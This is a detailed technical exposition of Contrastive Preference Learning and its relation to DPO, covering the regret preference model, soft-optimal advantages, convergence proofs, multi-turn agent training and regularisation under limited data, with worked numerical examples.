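with both sums running over all actions b. Taking the logarithm of the first line gives Q\*(s, a) = V\*(s) + α log π\*(a|s). If the agent uses some other probabilities π in this state, its value there is the average of Q\*(s, a) − α log π(a|s), which works out as

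V\*(s) − α Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/π\*(a|s)]

The sum in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no other choice of probabilities does as well as π\*.

Moving V\* to the other side gives the identity on which CPL depends:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) = α log π\*(a|s)

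Hejna and colleagues take this relation from Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proves it for tasks with chance and discounting. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy is soft-optimal if it and a set of state values satisfy the relation for every state and action.

With α and γ at 1, the corridor has these soft values:

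| Cell | V\* | π\*, right | A\*, right | A\*, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.76 | 0.63 | −0.46 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −3.22 | 0.79 | −0.24 | −1.54 |
| 2 | −2.46 | 0.83 | −0.19 | −1.76 |
| 3 | −1.65 | 0.84 | −0.18 | −1.81 |
| 4 | −0.82 | 0.84 | −0.18 | −1.82 |

In cell 4, going right is worth −1 and going left is worth −1 − 1.65 = −2.65. The exponentials of these values are 0.368 and 0.071, which add up to 0.439. The value of the cell is the logarithm of this sum, −0.82. Dividing 0.368 by 0.439 gives the probability of going right, 0.838, whose logarithm is −0.18. Subtracting the value of the cell from the value of going right gives the same number, −1 − (−0.82) = −0.18.

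The temperature α has to suit the task. With α at 2 in the undiscounted corridor, an agent's entropy bonuses could outweigh its step penalties, and the best policy would be to avoid reaching the goal.

In a deterministic environment, the identity also turns regret back into the sum of three terms that Knox and colleagues started from. Adding it up along a segment gives

−α Σ γᵗ log π\*(aₜ|sₜ) = V\*(s₀) − [partial return + γⁿV\*(sₙ)]

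For the walk from cell 4 to cell 2, the left side is 1.82 + 1.81 and the right side is −0.82 − (−2 − 2.46). Both equal about 3.63. Nachum and colleagues used this equation to train policies from known rewards, adjusting a policy and a value function until the two sides matched. CPL has only comparisons, so it has no rewards to put into the equation.

The identity holds exactly only for a soft-optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues tried several ways of computing advantages from a trained robot-control agent, including α log π. These methods are equivalent in theory, but the preferences computed from them did not fully agree.

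### Why the network learns a policy instead of advantages

A developer could train a network to output an advantage for every state and action, fit it to the comparisons and convert the result into a policy. Hejna and colleagues call this the naive approach. Its difficulty is that action probabilities add up to 1, so the identity imposes a condition on the advantages in every state:

Σ exp(A\*(s, a)/α) = 1

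An ordinary network's outputs don't have to satisfy this constraint. Suppose every estimate in the corridor is 0.5 too high. The network still predicts every comparison between equally long segments correctly, but the exponentials in each cell now add up to 1.65 instead of 1, so the estimates aren't the soft-optimal advantages of any reward function.

A program can easily compute the sum and correct the error when there are only two actions, but for continuous motor commands the sum becomes an integral over every possible command. The condition applies in every state, and each training update changes the integral. Hejna and colleagues consider enforcing the condition intractable for large networks.

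A policy network satisfies the condition automatically. For a short list of actions, its last layer converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For continuous actions, it usually outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the area under the curve is always 1. So α log π is a valid set of advantages whatever the network's weights are.

This also removes the constant error that made some agents in the corridor avoid finishing. Adding 1.5 to every log-probability would multiply every probability by about 4.5, so they would no longer add up to 1.

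### The loss and the training loop

To get CPL's preference model, Hejna and colleagues put the identity into the regret model, with a trainable policy π in place of π\*. Writing σ⁺ for the segment the rater preferred and σ⁻ for the other one, the predicted probability of the rater's answer is

P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻) = logistic(α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))

and the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

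CPL loss = −Σ log P(σ⁺ ≻ σ⁻)

with the sum running over all comparisons. The formula contains no reward, value function or transition probability.

Suppose that α and γ are both 1 and each segment has two steps. The policy gives the actions in the first segment, which the rater preferred, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and those in the second 0.2 and 0.5. The exponential of a segment's score is then the product of its action probabilities, 0.56 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first segment is 0.56/0.66, or about 0.85, so the comparison adds 0.16 to the loss. If the rater had preferred the second segment, the comparison would have added 1.89.

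Training raises the log-probabilities of the actions in the preferred segment and lowers those of the actions in the other segment. As when fitting a reward model, the update is small if the policy already predicts the preference well.

The temperature α determines how strongly the policy must favor the preferred segment's actions to predict a given preference probability. With α at 0.1, the same action probabilities predict a preference of only 54 per cent. To predict 85 per cent, the product of the action probabilities for the preferred segment would have to be about 30 million times the product for the other segment, instead of 5.6 times.

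The full procedure is short:

1. Collect segments from any source and ask raters to compare pairs of them.
2. If desired, pretrain the policy to imitate the actions in the segments.
3. Draw a batch of comparisons and compute the log-probability of every recorded action in the state where it occurred.
4. Multiply each log-probability by αγᵗ and add them up for each segment.
5. Compute the loss from the differences between the scores, adjust the network's weights to reduce it, and return to step 3.

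The policy never has to act in the environment during training. In their simulated robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues used batches of 96 comparisons when the network received the state directly. Each comparison contained two 64-step segments, so one update used 12,288 recorded actions. They set α to 0.1 and γ to 1, and added a regulariser to deal with the shortage of data.

For these robots, the policy was a bell curve of fixed width around a recommended motor command. The researchers computed the log-probability of a recorded command as the negative of its squared distance from the recommended one. Training therefore moves the recommendations towards the commands in preferred segments and away from those in rejected ones.

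CPL has some drawbacks. Each update has to process whole segments, which takes a lot of GPU memory if they are long. CPL also needs the rater's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard for a rater to communicate.

Some versions replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π_ref. The identity then becomes A\*(s, a) = α log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* also derives this form. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the penalty reduces to the entropy bonus when the reference policy gives all actions equal probability. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the loss with a reference policy to learn safe behaviour from recorded data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for language models, is the special case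 of this loss in which segments are one step long and start in the same state.

### Ranking more than two segments

The word "contrastive" comes from a family of methods that train a network to tell a positive example from negative ones. Hejna and colleagues identify the CPL loss as a case of noise contrastive estimation, a 2010 method. The preferred segment is the positive example, the rejected segment is the negative one, and the score is the discounted sum of log-probabilities.

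Raters can also rank several segments at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best segment, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice follows the same exponential rule as a comparison of two segments.

Suppose that a third segment joins the earlier two, with action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and therefore a product of 0.24. The three products add up to 0.90. The probability that the rater ranks the 0.56 segment first and the 0.24 segment second is

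(0.56/0.90) × (0.24/0.34) ≈ 0.44

and the ranking adds −log 0.44, or 0.82, to the loss. With only two segments, the formula reduces to the ordinary CPL loss.

Each factor has the same form as InfoNCE, a loss used to train large image and text networks by comparing one positive example with many negatives. Hejna and colleagues therefore hoped that CPL would scale equally well, though a shared formula is only weak evidence of that. They also describe a simpler way to use rankings, which is to split a ranked batch into all its pairs, so that 32 segments give 496 comparisons.

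### Every CPL policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function *consistent* if it is the soft-optimal advantage of some reward function. They prove that CPL always learns a consistent one.

Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and use α log π(a|s) as the reward. If an agent follows some policy π′, its expected reward plus entropy bonus in state s is

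Σ π′(a|s) [α log π(a|s) − α log π′(a|s)] = −α KL(π′‖π)

This can't be above zero, and it equals zero only if π′ and π are the same in that state. The agent therefore does best by following π everywhere. Every state then has a value of 0, so the advantage of each action is its reward, α log π(a|s), which completes the proof.

Suppose a half-trained policy goes right in the corridor with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. The matching rewards, with α at 1, are −0.22 and −1.61. An agent that follows the policy gets an average reward of −0.50 per step and an entropy bonus of +0.50, for a total of zero. If it always went right, it would get −0.22 per step and no bonus, which is a lower total.

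The proof also shows that an earlier result by Knox and colleagues, about mistaking advantages for rewards, holds in this setting. Using the exact soft-optimal advantage as the reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

Hejna and colleagues conclude that CPL learns the optimal policy for some reward function "no matter the amount of preference data used". An untrained network is also optimal for some reward function, since the proof applies to any policy with positive probabilities. Consistency rules out invalid advantages, such as those with a constant error, but it doesn't show that the policy is related to what the rater wants.

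Nor does a policy determine a unique reward. Cao and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour. They prove that for any such policy and any choice of state values v, exactly one reward function makes that policy soft-optimal with those values:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, state the same result for continuous state spaces. The five cells of the corridor have ten rewards between them, but only five independent action probabilities. Even a perfectly learned policy leaves five numbers undetermined.

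The policy, like the advantages, therefore suits only the environment where people judged the behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that a learner could recover the reward, up to a constant, if it had soft-optimal policies for that reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. CPL does not meet these conditions because it learns one policy in one environment.

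### Convergence with unlimited comparisons

A second theorem connects the learned policy to the rater's wishes. It shows that CPL recovers π\* exactly if the rater's answers follow the regret model with soft-optimal advantages, every possible pair of segments of some length k appears infinitely often, and the network can represent π\*.

As in the proof of identifiability, the best-fitting policy must predict the right probability for every pair. Write Â for the learned advantage, α log π, and Â(σ) and A\*(σ) for the discounted sums along a segment. Since the logistic curve never gives the same probability for two different score gaps, every pair must satisfy

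Â(σ₁) − Â(σ₀) = A\*(σ₁) − A\*(σ₀)

It remains to show that matching these differences between whole segments forces the advantages to match for every single action.

Hejna and colleagues do this by induction, with α set to 1. They exponentiate both sides and sum over all possible last actions of σ₁. Because exp(A\*) and exp(Â) each sum to 1 over the actions in a state, the last step drops out, leaving the same equation for a segment one step shorter. Repeating this removes one step after another.

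The argument works if γ is 1, as it was in the paper's robot experiments. With discounting, the last advantage is multiplied by a power of γ, and the exponentials no longer add up to 1. For example, if the last step has action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the discount is 0.9, the terms are 0.8^0.9 and 0.2^0.9, which add up to 1.05. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.07. If the true and learned policies differ, their totals can differ too, so they may not cancel.

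The theorem is still correct, and a small change repairs the proof. Let D(s, a) = Â(s, a) − A\*(s, a) be the error in the learned advantage. Compare two segments that are identical except for the last action, which is a in one and b in the other. The matching condition means that the discounted sum of errors is the same for both. All the earlier steps cancel, which leaves

γᵏ⁻¹ D(s, a) = γᵏ⁻¹ D(s, b)

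Since γ is positive, D(s, a) = D(s, b). The discount multiplies both sides equally, so it makes no difference. The error can therefore depend on the state but not on the action, and we can write it as d(s). Normalisation then determines its size:

1 = Σ exp(Â(s, a)/α) = exp(d(s)/α) × Σ exp(A\*(s, a)/α) = exp(d(s)/α)

The only solution is d(s) = 0, so the learned advantage equals the true one and the learned policy equals π\*.

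This covers every state that can come last in a segment. An agent may never be able to return to some states, such as a starting position, so they can't come last in a longer segment. For these states, one can work backwards. Once the errors at all later positions are known to be zero, comparing two segments that differ in an earlier action, and in whatever follows it, gives the same result for that action. Every state can come first in a segment, so this eventually covers all states.

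The conclusion is stronger than the one Knox and colleagues prove for ordinary regret, because it determines the exact probability of every action instead of just the set of optimal policies. It also needs stronger assumptions, because CPL infers the size of each advantage from how often the rater chooses one segment over another, whereas their proof uses only the ranking of segments. A rater with a different choice curve would lead CPL to different probabilities. If the rater never makes mistakes, the loss may have no minimum, because making the preferred actions more probable can always reduce it further.

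### When even the best action has regret

An ordinary optimal action has zero regret. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so with a finite set of actions even the best one has a probability below 1 and a negative advantage. In the corridor with α at 1, going right has a regret of 0.18 in cell 4 and 0.46 in cell 0. (With continuous actions, π is a density and can exceed 1, so an action can also have a positive advantage.)

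With soft regret, the model no longer predicts a tie between the walks from cell 0 to cell 2 and from cell 2 to cell 4, which both had zero regret before. Their soft regrets are 0.70 and 0.37, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer the second walk with 58 per cent probability. For the walks towards and away from the goal between cells 2 and 4, the prediction falls only from 98 to 96 per cent.

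The difference is larger if several actions are equally good. Suppose one door opens when the agent presses any of ten identical buttons, and another has a single button, which the agent has to press. With α at 1, pressing any one of the ten has a probability of 0.1 and a regret of 2.3, while pressing the single button has no regret. The soft model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer the single-button clip 91 per cent of the time, though neither agent did anything wrong. People are unlikely to judge this way.

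The entropy bonus can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can leave without penalty or take a penalty of 0.5 to reach the door with ten buttons, where the episode ends. Reaching the door earns no reward, but the choice of buttons adds log 10, about 2.3, to the value of that route. The soft-optimal policy therefore takes that route 86 per cent of the time. The theorem guarantees convergence to this policy, not to the ordinary optimal one.

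Both effects shrink as the temperature α falls, and Cao and colleagues note that the problem reduces to the ordinary one as α approaches zero. When α is 0.1, the agent pays only 6 per cent of the time, and the predicted preference for the single button drops to 56 per cent.

A low temperature also lets CPL more closely fit raters who judge by ordinary regret. Such a rater prefers going right to going left with 88 per cent probability in cell 4 and 73 per cent in cell 0. With α at 1, CPL can match both answers with a policy that goes right with probability 0.88 in cell 4 and 0.73 in cell 0. But it then predicts a 55 per cent preference for going right in cell 4 over going right in cell 0, when the rater has no preference between the two. With α at 0.1, CPL can match the same two answers with a policy that goes right with probability very close to 1 in both cells, and the false preference almost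 disappears.

The human evidence for the regret model is based on ordinary regret, which has no entropy bonus. Knox and colleagues used this version to calculate the regret of each drive in the delivery game, so their results support the model behind CPL only where the two versions make similar predictions.

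## Why DPO suits text generation and what other processes require

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO from the regret model as the case of CPL with one step and a reference policy.

The state is the prompt, x, and the action is the model's whole answer, y. The process ends once the model has answered, so the value of an answer is just its reward, and its advantage is

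A\*(x, y) = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

Both answers have the same V\*(x), which cancels when we subtract one advantage from the other. Only the difference in reward remains, so a rater who judges by regret makes the same choices as one who judges by partial return.

The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the model as it was before preference training. Since the advantage is now α log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the CPL loss becomes the DPO loss:

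DPO loss = −Σ log logistic(α log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − α log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Papers on DPO usually write β instead of α.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 2 in a billion and the rejected one 4 in a billion, and training changes these to 3 and 2 in a billion. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and 0.5. With α at 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first answer is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75 per cent. With α at 0.1, it is only 53 per cent. For a given α, the prediction depends on the ratio by which training has changed each probability, so an answer gets no advantage from having been likely under the reference policy.

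The team that introduced DPO in 2023 started from rewards instead of regret. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to get

r(x, y) = α log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could give. Nobody can compute that sum, but it is the same for both answers and cancels. The last term, α log Z(x), is V\*(x) under another name, which is why the two derivations lead to the same loss.

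### From whole answers to tokens

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) therefore describe text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the next state is the text with that token added. They point out that the standard two-stage method already works this way in its second stage, although its reward model scores whole answers.

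The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The loss stays the same, but each token's log-ratio now has a meaning of its own. It is the optimal advantage of that token:

α log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where s′ is the text after adding token a. The right-hand side is the reward with V\* as a shaping potential. Rafailov and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by working with advantages: for any reward function over tokens, the log-ratios of its optimal policy predict the same preferences between complete answers.

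Researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and looked at the log-ratios it gave to individual tokens. One post described a job offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary of the post to mention 250k and a management position. Both errors stood out in the log-ratios, while the values for the other tokens changed little.

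Comparisons of whole answers can reveal which token was wrong. Suppose a summary consists of two tokens, the salary and the type of job, and the reference policy gets each right half the time. A finished summary earns a reward of 1 for each correct token. With α at 1, the best policy gets each token right with probability 0.73. A correct token has a log-ratio of log(0.73/0.5), or 0.38, and a wrong one has a log-ratio of log(0.27/0.5), or −0.62. The wrong job gets −0.62 whether or not the salary is right. Raters compare only whole summaries, but the probabilities of the four possible summaries determine the probability of each token.

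That argument assumes plenty of comparisons, and the Reddit examples are only a few illustrations. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives a less encouraging example, a maths tutoring conversation in which the implicit rewards of individual tokens varied widely and the same token's reward rose and fell during training. Rewards for whole turns were steadier. From the twentieth training step onwards, the model's first turn consistently had the highest reward, which fits the importance of clearing up ambiguity early.

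The advantage view also explains why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less probable. The average log-ratio under the reference policy is negative whenever the trained policy differs from the reference policy. In the example above, it is (0.38 − 0.62)/2, or −0.12 per token. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers typical of the reference policy, so their log-ratios also fall on average. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same decline with CPL in a simulated robot task.

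Another consequence of the theory is that searching for a DPO model's most probable answer amounts to searching for one with a high reward. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. Keeping five candidates improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the answers became extremely long and the win rate dropped, perhaps because the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

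### The terms that text generation removes

In other processes, the log-ratios don't add up to the difference in partial return. To see what is missing, take a segment of k steps in any MDP. The log-ratio of each step is still its advantage, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ), and with discounting the luck in the step is

luckₜ = rₜ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)

Adding the two removes Q\*, and solving for the reward gives

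rₜ = α log[π\*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] + V\*(sₜ) − γV\*(sₜ₊₁) + luckₜ

Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up the steps makes all the values between the first and last states cancel, which leaves

partial return = α Σ γᵗ log[π\*(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] + V\*(s₀) − γᵏV\*(sₖ) + Σ γᵗ luckₜ

The sum of log-ratios is the segment's negated regret. The two preference models differ by the start value, the end value and the luck.

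When a rater compares complete answers to one prompt, the regret and partial return models agree because three conditions hold: the answers share a start state, they end in terminal states, and adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. With γ set to 1, the CPL loss then reduces to the DPO loss, and the developer doesn't have to choose between the models.

The agreement can easily fail to hold even with text. If a rater compares unfinished answers, the end values remain, because one draft may be much easier to complete than the other. If the answers belong to different prompts, the start values remain.

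### A robot that can take the lift

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel upstairs. Taking the stairs has a reward of −2 and always gets it to the landing, and walking from there to the door has a reward of −1. Taking the lift has a reward of −1 and gets it to the landing half the time. The other half, the lift sticks, and the robot waits for an engineer, which has a reward of −5 and ends the episode. The expected total reward is −3 for the stairs and −4 for the lift.

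When α and γ are both 1 and the reference policy takes the lift half the time, the start state has a value of −3.38 and the best policy takes the stairs with probability 0.73. The first four numbers in each row add up to the partial return.

| Segment | Log-ratio | Start value | Minus end value | Luck | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 0.38 | −3.38 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Lift, works | −0.62 | −3.38 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
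| Lift, sticks | −0.62 | −3.38 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Landing to door | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A rater who judges by partial return and compares the stairs with the lift prefers the lift 73 per cent of the time, even when the lift sticks, because the clip ends before the long wait. A loss that contains only log-ratios can fit these answers by giving the lift a probability of 0.73, although the stairs should have the higher probability.

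Longer clips reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If each clip runs to the end of the episode, the partial returns are −3 for the stairs, −2 for a lift that works and −6 for one that sticks. The rater now prefers the lift 73 per cent of the time when it works and 5 per cent of the time when it sticks. The policy that best fits an equal mixture of these comparisons takes the lift 39 per cent of the time, instead of the correct 27 per cent. The start and end values no longer matter, so the whole error comes from luck in whether the lift sticks.

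The start value matters when the rater compares the stairs with the walk from the landing. Under partial return, the rater prefers the walk because less of the journey is left. The robot has only one action on the landing, so training can't change the log-ratio there. Training can fit the preference only by making the stairs less probable, although they are the better choice.

A rater who judges by regret prefers the stairs to the lift 73 per cent of the time, whether or not the lift sticks. Regret here includes the penalty for departing from the reference policy. This rater's score is the log-ratio alone, so the formula doesn't use the other columns and the loss leads to the right policy.

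For longer segments, the CPL loss with a reference policy is

loss = −Σ log logistic(α Σ γᵗ log[π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)/π_ref(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)] − α Σ γᵗ log[π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)/π_ref(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)])

Hejna and colleagues call this "essentially a multi-step generalization of DPO". It allows segments that start in different states, stop partway through a task or depend on chance. They first trained the reference policy to imitate the recorded behaviour, and found that this version worked in many settings, even though the simulated raters had used a measure of regret that included an entropy bonus but no reference policy.

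They suggest that such a loss could suit raters who have seen only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine anything very different. This assumption is stronger than it may appear, because in a task with several steps, the rater would have to judge each action expecting the agent to stay close to the reference policy afterwards.

CPL's extra generality therefore comes from assuming that raters judge by regret. If they judge by partial return instead, their answers also reflect the start value, end value and luck, even though the loss leaves these out. Subjects in the delivery game underweighted the start of each drive, so human answers would probably still reflect part of the start value. It is unclear whether they would also reflect luck.

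### Agents that receive replies

Language models increasingly work as agents that run code, search websites or talk to users over many turns. The reply from the code, website or user becomes part of the state, but the model doesn't choose it. Whether a DPO-style loss is still correct depends on where the reply comes from.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, studied models that solve maths problems by writing code and reading its output. Some earlier work had applied DPO to the whole record, as if the model had written the output too. Xiong and colleagues instead add up log-ratios only for the text the model wrote. Their derivation contains the same start value and luck as the formula above. The start value cancels because both attempts begin with the same problem, and there is no luck because the same code produces the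 same output. (The printed loss has the preferred and rejected attempts the wrong way round.)

The researchers treated attempts with correct final answers as preferred and repeated the training on new attempts by the updated model. The accuracy of Gemma-1.1-it-7B rose from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. Gemma-2-it-9B gained 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points on the same sets. These gains fit the theory but do not prove it, because a loss can improve a model without being exactly right.

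Xiong and colleagues warn that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model, because replies vary. They show that the luck in a trajectory rarely exceeds about four times its standard deviation, so the bias should be small when replies are predictable or hardly affect the outcome. To correct the bias, a developer would have to train a value network and use it to estimate the luck in each trajectory. They acknowledge that the method then starts to look like ordinary reinforcement learning.

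Rafailov and colleagues suggested training web-browsing agents with DPO on complete trajectories, which they thought could teach an agent to explore optimally. Their proof covers this only if the web returns the same page for the same action. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) applies DPO to dialogues in which the model asks for missing details, calls a tool or finishes the task. Its states contain the user's words and the tool's response, so the luck term may also be nonzero there.

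*SDPO* (2025), a paper on agents in social situations, criticises an earlier method, ETO, for extending DPO to whole interactions "without rigorous proof". ETO's loss sums the log-ratios of every turn, so it is the CPL loss with a reference policy and γ = 1. The regret model would justify this extension, even when replies are unpredictable, but only if preferences follow regret.

Many preferences used to train agents don't come from people. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of DPO in which the preferred trajectory is the one with better reasoning or a correct final solution. A program that checks only the final solution judges by outcome, so it would favour the lift whenever the lift happened to work. The regret assumption can't justify the loss in that case, so the developer needs either a predictable environment or an estimate of how much luck affected the outcome.

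The paper instead objects that this supervision is too coarse for reasoning over many turns, since one label covers the whole trajectory. This is consistent with the token example, which shows that unlimited comparisons can reveal which decision was wrong. But a real dataset may contain too few trajectories that differ in the places needed to identify that decision.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that there is a more basic obstacle: Z, DPO's sum over possible answers, can't cancel because it depends on the state, and an agent is in a different state at every turn. But they base this on the single-turn formula for the optimal policy, which contains the immediate reward. Over several turns, the formula contains Q\* instead, and the value left over from one turn cancels with the value from the next. When complete trajectories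 start from the same state, the only value terms that don't cancel are those due to luck in which states the agent reached.

DMPO penalises changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in its choices within each state. A single normalising constant, Z, then covers every state, and dividing each score by a measure of the trajectory's length makes Z cancel. The resulting loss gives early turns more weight. With five turns and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last turn counts 16 per cent as much as the first. *SDPO* objects that the derivation applies the discount twice.

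DMPO did better than the methods it was compared with in simulated shopping, science and household tasks. But Shi and colleagues concede that the policy their derivation calls for may not exist, because an agent can't freely choose how often it visits each state. They call the loss a good approximation and believe that no loss can be exact in general for multi-turn tasks. CPL's convergence theorem provides an exception if the raters judge by regret.

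They also criticise CPL for requiring segments of equal length. CPL's convergence theorem does assume this, but complete trajectories can meet the condition if they are padded with the resting steps that Knox and colleagues add after an episode ends. An agent has only one possible action in a resting state, so each extra step has a log-ratio of zero and leaves the score unchanged.

### The missing discount factor in conversations

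Knox and colleagues apply the regret model to chatbots turn by turn. The chatbot's whole answer is one action, and the user's reply leads to the next state. They treat the choice of tokens within an answer as a separate problem, because the chatbot does not interact with the user until the answer is complete.

The developers of ChatGPT, the Sparrow chatbot and Llama 2 learned a reward from comparisons of single answers, then trained the model to maximise the reward of each answer without counting later turns, in effect setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision, since rewards in a task with many steps are supposed to add up. The choice can't be justified from the data either, because one-step partial returns don't depend on γ.

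Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. If the model guesses what the user meant, it gives a useful answer half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, and the conversation ends. If it asks for clarification, it gets a reward of 0 now and 1 on the next turn. Asking is worth more without discounting, but a model trained on these rewards with a discount factor γ of 0 will guess, because only the immediate reward counts.

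If raters judge by regret, the developer learns advantages, which are 0 for asking and −0.5 for guessing. The model then only has to pick the answer with the highest advantage, so setting γ to 0 does no harm. This interpretation leaves the training code unchanged. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* also interprets feedback on language models as regret, though it uses a different standard of comparison.

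The same reasoning applies to DPO on answers from the middle of a conversation. Both answers follow the same earlier messages, so the start value cancels even though the user's next reply is unpredictable. DPO also learns how to handle the rest of the conversation if raters judge by regret, but it learns to guess what the user wants if they judge only the answer in front of them.

There is some evidence that ordinary labels undervalue clarifying questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, 2024), which Knox co-wrote, suggests that models fail to ask them because raters see only the conversation up to the answer. The researchers instead simulated the turns that would follow each answer and chose the preferred one by its expected outcome. This improved F1, a score that combines accuracy and coverage of the possible answers, by 5 per cent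 compared with standard labels. If raters' labels already reflected the full value of a question, simulating later turns should have added little, though the result doesn't show what raters have in mind.

*CollabLLM* (2025) likewise simulates the rest of a conversation to estimate how a response will affect it. *RTPO* (2026) notes that when agents are trained by reinforcement learning, the immediate reward is often zero until the last turn, so a turn's quality shows mainly in what it makes possible later. Both methods estimate future value separately, whereas Knox and colleagues' interpretation relies on raters to include it in their judgements, so raters have to guess what the user will say next.

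## Limited data and the need for regularisation

CPL finds the right policy if every possible pair of segments appears infinitely often. But a real dataset leaves out most of the actions an agent could take, so many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that mostly take actions no rater has judged.

Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The dataset compares only the first two actions, and raters prefer each of them half the time. The loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of these two actions, so it is lowest whenever they are equally probable. Policies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 therefore both reach the minimum loss of log 2, about 0.69, per comparison. The second policy takes the third action 80 per cent of the time, although the data contain no information about how good that action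 is.

Both policies are optimal for some reward function, as CPL's consistency result requires. With α at 1, the second policy is soft-optimal if the reward for the third action is log 8 (about 2.1) higher than for the others. Normalisation prevents all the actions in a state from sharing the same error, but here the first two can share one because the third compensates for it.

### Changes that leave the loss the same

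CPL with finite data is a form of logistic regression. Write log π for the list of log-probabilities of every action in every state. Each comparison i has a matching list xᵢ, with γᵗ for an action that the preferred segment takes at step t, −γᵗ for one that the rejected segment takes, and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

loss = −Σ log logistic(α xᵢ · log π)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Stacking the lists xᵢ gives a matrix X. Its null space contains every change to log π that leaves all these sums, and therefore the loss, the same.

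In the example, the rows of X are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). If a policy has probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, subtracting log 4 from the first two log-probabilities and adding it to the third gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The dot product of each row with this change is zero, so the change lies in the null space of X.

Hejna and colleagues extend the argument to any process with a finite set of actions. They take a change in the null space that affects recorded actions, then adjust the probability of an unseen action in each affected state so that the total is still 1. One of their robot datasets had 10,000 comparisons between 20,000 segments of 64 steps, so the loss depended on 1.28 million recorded actions but had only 10,000 differences to fit. A neural network can't adjust all those probabilities independently, which narrows the choice of policies, though not necessarily to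 good ones.

The robot policies show what can go wrong when the rater's answers never conflict and the loss has no minimum. Suppose that in some state the rater always prefers a motor command of 1 to a command of 0, and the policy recommends m. These policies score a command by the negative of its squared distance from m, so the difference in scores is

α[m² − (m − 1)²] = α(2m − 1)

This grows without limit as m increases. Training keeps pushing the recommendation past 1, the command the rater liked, and towards commands that are not in the data.

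### Whether the problem is convex

Hejna and colleagues describe the CPL problem as convex but not strictly convex, so it may have many solutions, but any local minimum is also a global one. The loss is convex in log π. However, they argue that the requirement for probabilities to sum to 1 is convex because the exponential function is convex, and that reasoning works for an inequality constraint, not for an equality like this one.

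Suppose one policy gives the two actions in a state probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating gives 0.4 for each action. These sum to 0.8 instead of 1, so the result isn't a policy. The average of two valid solutions to a convex problem is always valid, so the problem isn't convex in the log-probabilities.

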